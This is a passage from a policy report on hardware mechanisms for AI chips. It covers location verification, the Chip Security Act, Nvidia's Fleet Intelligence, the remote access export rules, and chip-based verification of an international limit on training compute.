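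This is a good answer for attestation, because the owner knows what the chip is reporting and a well-designed report contains little beyond the claim itself. It is a weaker answer for licenses. An openly documented license check is not a back door in the usual sense, because it isn't hidden, but a foreign buyer may care more about who controls it. The two mechanisms are also connected, since CNAS suggests that a regulator could withhold a license from an owner who refuses a legally required verification. The owner would then be making the claims under threat of losing the use of the chip.

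The limit to data center chips is not firm either. CNAS would prefer chip companies to make their consumer and data center products more distinct, so that consumer devices could be left alone. But it says some limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs could be useful if the government ever restricts their export, and the Commerce Department already requires notification for exports of some of them. GPUs in gaming computers could certainly run on-chip security features, but most other electronics are probably safe from such an extension for technical reasons. *Trusted Chips*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that 70 to 80 percent of the semiconductor market consists largely of parts that could not run these features, such as sensors and power components.

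### China's questions to Nvidia

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a data center chip for the Chinese market. According to the official news agency Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting material, citing Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information.

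TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* quotes the regulator's statement. The regulator mentioned that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking and location features. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature tracking and remote shutdown technology.

In a statement carried by Fortune (2025), Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them." It went further in an August blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." The post objects to controls that could disable a GPU remotely without the user's knowledge and consent, and points out that Nvidia's products are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. Because CNAS focuses on data center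 chips, its proposal would leave many such devices unaffected. Users would also know about a license that was openly announced, but they would hardly be consenting to it, since a buyer could not refuse the license and still use the chip.

Outsiders can't easily confirm Nvidia's denial, for the same reasons they can't easily verify how a chip was made. Answering a timing signal doesn't give anyone control over a chip, so Nvidia could reject kill switches and still consider a software location check feasible, as the CAIS Action Fund says it does. But the Chinese regulator objected to tracking as well as shutdown, so leaving out a kill switch might not have satisfied it.

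No American law required either feature at the time. The regulator was reacting partly to proposals, which is a bad sign for CNAS's plan to reward chip firms with access to foreign buyers. That access is worth little if the buyers do not want chips with the mechanisms.

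## What use are they for export controls and international agreements?

The location verification bill that worried China when it questioned Nvidia in July 2025 was then only a proposal. By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing it. Location verification is the narrowest of the mechanisms, since it neither stops a chip from working nor monitors what the chip computes. It has advanced much further than the operating licenses and cluster limits that CNAS and RAND proposed in 2024.

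### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to catch smuggled chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, an article on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that a package of changes to the Senate's version would include the act.

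On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for adding it and related chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. As of December 4, the leaders had not released the final text, and the act was not yet law.

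The final terms may differ from those that Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, proposed in June. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every exported data center AI chip. The mechanism would have to reliably show whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to another country that Commerce names.

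Despite its name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. Commerce could accept any of these:

- Regular audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be.
- Regular statements, from an American company or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for. The text calls these "attestations," but they are a company's word and not a chip's signed report.
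- Location checks that measure how long a chip takes to answer a server.
- Anything else that Commerce thinks would show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a "geofencing" mechanism that ties a chip to a permitted area, or a location check that needs new hardware. It does not prohibit them either, but it falls far short of requiring an operating license.

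The bill has also become less demanding. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Laiba Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, closely compared two versions. Rehman found that the original gave Commerce 180 days to require the first mechanisms, that stronger mechanisms might now come four years after the act, and that Commerce "may" require them where the earlier text said it "shall." The March version also obliged Commerce to make companies report failed checks, but Huizenga's June text makes this optional. If the June text became law in December 2026, companies could export chips without any mechanism until December 2027.

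Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can have the chips in place that day. The smugglers in CNAS's Malaysian example did much the same.

### Feasibility and Foster's licensing plan

The chip industry argued that the technology was not ready. John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). The technology trade association CCIA and several other groups wrote a letter urging Congress to let the industry and NIST evaluate the options together before requiring anything.

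Nvidia belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says the company was more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review in November. Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, but his account is plausible because prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100. The association's objection to "on-chip mechanisms" is also weaker against a text that would let Commerce accept audits.

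Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a license to operate advanced GPUs and a license check before a chip could connect. This is close to what CNAS and RAND proposed in 2024. But if chips had to contact a server before starting, a network fault could stop honest customers from using them, a problem that offline licensing avoids. Whether online or offline, licensing would also need much better protection against tampering than a location check that only produces leads for investigators.

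### Nvidia's software and the remote access rule

On November 30, without waiting for Congress to act, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The company was facing questions at the time about reports that its most advanced chips had reached China.

Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes Fleet Intelligence as a free service that shows customers where their GPUs are, monitors the machines' health and uses cryptography to check the chips' integrity. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, reports that the records of each chip's identity and location feed into audits by BIS. Nvidia says the software already monitors more than 100,000 data center GPUs.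 The company will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that the products are still there.

The requirement is useful mainly because Nvidia can refuse to sell to a company that will not comply. A smuggler can leave the software off, but then a group of chips stops reporting and Nvidia knows which customer to ask. As announced, the requirement covers only neoclouds, so it would miss a shell company that described itself as something else when it bought chips.

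Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal.

Chinese companies can also get around the controls without smuggling, for example by renting chips in a Malaysian data center and using them over the internet. A location check would not detect this, because the chips are where they are supposed to be. In November 2026, BIS issued remote access rules to close this gap. As Martin describes them, companies now need a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Nvidia said it would implement the rules worldwide and asked Congress to give them a firmer legal basis.

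Export controls restrict who may buy chips and don't rely on anything in the chips themselves. A hardware mechanism could in principle help by reporting which program a chip was running or how much work it had done, but neither report would identify the person renting the chip. The cloud company would have to do that through its own customer checks.

### What location checks would add

The most careful assessment of location checks is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026. It judges methods by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It favors delay measurements from a central system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It rates delay measurement above other ways of locating a chip remotely, and above inventory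 software, video inspections and having owners mail chips in. Delay measurement also costs less than visiting every site, and the savings grow with the number of chips.

CSET concludes that the system's cost would be "feasible but non-trivial." The system would generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET thinks policymakers have neglected its significant shortcomings.

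A made-up example shows why a failed check is only a lead. Suppose the United States has exported a million chips and smugglers have diverted 10,000 of them. The system flags 90 percent of the diverted chips, but also 1 percent of the rest, perhaps because of slow networks. Investigators would get 9,000 real alarms and 9,900 false ones. They could still work through these, because chips sit together in data centers and one visit could settle thousands of alarms. But automatically disabling every flagged chip would shut down more legally held chips than smuggled ones.

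CSET recommends that BIS first let companies try different methods and then decide whether to require a particular one. It also recommends that a single body be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and that an independent, BIS-certified organization run the servers. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence falls short of this because Nvidia profits from the sales that the software is supposed to check, which is the kind of conflict of interest CSET wants to avoid.

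### What came of the CNAS recommendations

None of the CNAS recommendations appears to have been carried out in full. CNAS wanted an executive order creating a working group under NIST, government-run security testing and a public prize for breaking existing chips' protections, but there is little sign that the government adopted any of these. It did take up location verification, which was not central to the CNAS plan. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar presents the Chip Security Act as carrying out part of President Trump's AI Action Plan.

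Legislation in Congress keeps a weaker form of CNAS's main bargain, which was better access to foreign markets in return for more secure chips. The Senate version, introduced in May 2025, linked chip security to more flexible controls and larger shipments to partner countries. Huizenga's text would have the Commerce Department develop incentives for the industry and report to Congress on whether to relax controls for chips with the mechanisms. A report gives firms much less reason to pay for the research than the advance promise of market access that CNAS had in mind.

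Still, Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval.

So far, though, export controls have expanded alongside chip tracking. The remote access rules add license requirements for five countries. The same defense package would include the AI Overwatch Act, which Faisal says would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Location checks are probably too weak to justify the looser controls CNAS hoped for, because they detect diverted chips but don't disable them.

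### What a treaty would have to verify

Export controls involve one government setting rules for its own companies' products, whereas a treaty requires each government to convince the others that it is keeping a promise, possibly using chips that a rival's companies designed. Each would want to know whether the others were complying without revealing its own models, data, training methods or military projects.

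Suppose two countries agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order.

Verifying a treaty would first require a registry of AI chips that lists each chip's owner and location. Because only a few factories make advanced chips, each country could check the other's list against production and sales records. Huizenga's text would allow Commerce to keep a similar record of exported chips, and Rehman wants to make it compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty. But Huizenga's text exempts chips inside the United States, which a treaty partner would most want to count.

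Each registered chip would then use remote attestation to report how much work it had done. The reports would also have to identify which chips worked together on each job, because the total work would not distinguish training one forbidden model from training a thousand small ones. If 100,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days in either case.

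The verifier would also have to link jobs over time. A developer could train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, save it, and start another job of the same size from the saved copy. Each job would be under the limit, but the finished model would have used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. To catch this, the chips could sign a short fingerprint of the model at the start and end of every job. If the fingerprint at the start of one job matched the one at the end of another, the verifier would add up the operations from both jobs, without seeing the model. A tiny change to the saved copy would produce a different fingerprint, so the developer would also have to prove that any job without a match had started from scratch.

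Finally, inspectors would visit the data centers to confirm that the registered chips were there, that nobody had tampered with them, and that no unregistered chips were in use alongside them, though they could check only the sites they knew about.

### Old and undeclared chips

At the same speed, about 8,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in a year. The 2,400 smuggled chips in the CNAS example would take a little over three years. At 700 watts each, the maximum for a common version of the H100, the 8,000 chips would need 5.6 megawatts, and perhaps 10 with servers and cooling. A site of that size would be far easier to hide than one with a million chips.

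Chips made before the agreement would be the larger gap at first. They would lack a meter that a rival government could trust, and a firmware update would not protect them against tampering by an owner with a good laboratory. The two countries could move old chips to sites with permanent inspectors, restrict their network connections, or destroy them. They could also wait for the chips to wear out, but training methods would improve in the meantime. If a new method halved the computation needed for a given capability, 4,000 hidden chips could do the work of 8,000. The limit of 10^26 would also allow more capable models than the negotiators had intended, so the two countries would need a way to lower it.

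Countries outside the agreement would not have to register anything. Members could refuse to sell them chips, but would then face the same problem as with export controls, including smuggling.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

In 2025, Petrie, who had worked on the firmware license, and Aarne, who had worked on the CNAS report, joined two colleagues in proposing the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a design made with treaties in mind. A "guarantee processor" would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip. Signed updates could change the rules this processor applies, even once the chips were in use. The design would be open source.

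A guarantee processor could check what work a chip does as well as how much. To enforce the limit in the example, the processors could attach to each model a running count of the operations used to train it, and encrypt both whenever the developer saved a copy. Only other chips with guarantee processors could open the copy, and they would continue the count from where it stopped. At 10^26 operations, they would block further training. Neither government would have to see the other's models or counts.

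Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements that use chips only to help countries prove compliance from those that use chips to enforce a common set of rules. Enforcement by the chips gives a country less time to break the agreement before others can respond, but it makes control over the chips' updates extremely valuable. An agreement that uses chips only for proof seems much easier to negotiate. A country that left such an agreement would lose its rivals' confidence but could still use its computers.

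### Verification before the chips are ready

Ansari's 2026 review rated hardware mechanisms by maturity and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. In the example, governments could begin registries, audits and delay measurements fairly soon, but they could not yet buy an AI chip with a meter that a hostile state could not falsify, or one that could prove which other chips had worked on the same large job. The flexHEG enclosure is also still a research project. Each year without these mechanisms adds to the stock of old chips that a treaty would have to deal with in some other way.

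Several alternatives require less from the chip. Inspectors could use MIRI's system of network taps and reruns to check a developer's account of a training job. They would probably have to do the reruns in a guarded building at the data center, so that the model and data never left. This could confirm that the declared work was real, but the taps would also have to detect any undeclared work.

Sites that claimed only to run finished models could instead accept slow connections between their servers, like the ones Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested. Inspectors can check cables and simple network devices more easily than the inside of a chip, although training methods that need less communication between servers would make this limit less effective.

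Governments could also set a limit that is easier to check, such as a cap on the number of AI chips at one site. A cap would obstruct some harmless work, and a country might still train a large model across several sites. But enforcing it would require only a registry and inspectors, so an agreement could start with a cap while newer chips with better mechanisms gradually replaced the old ones.
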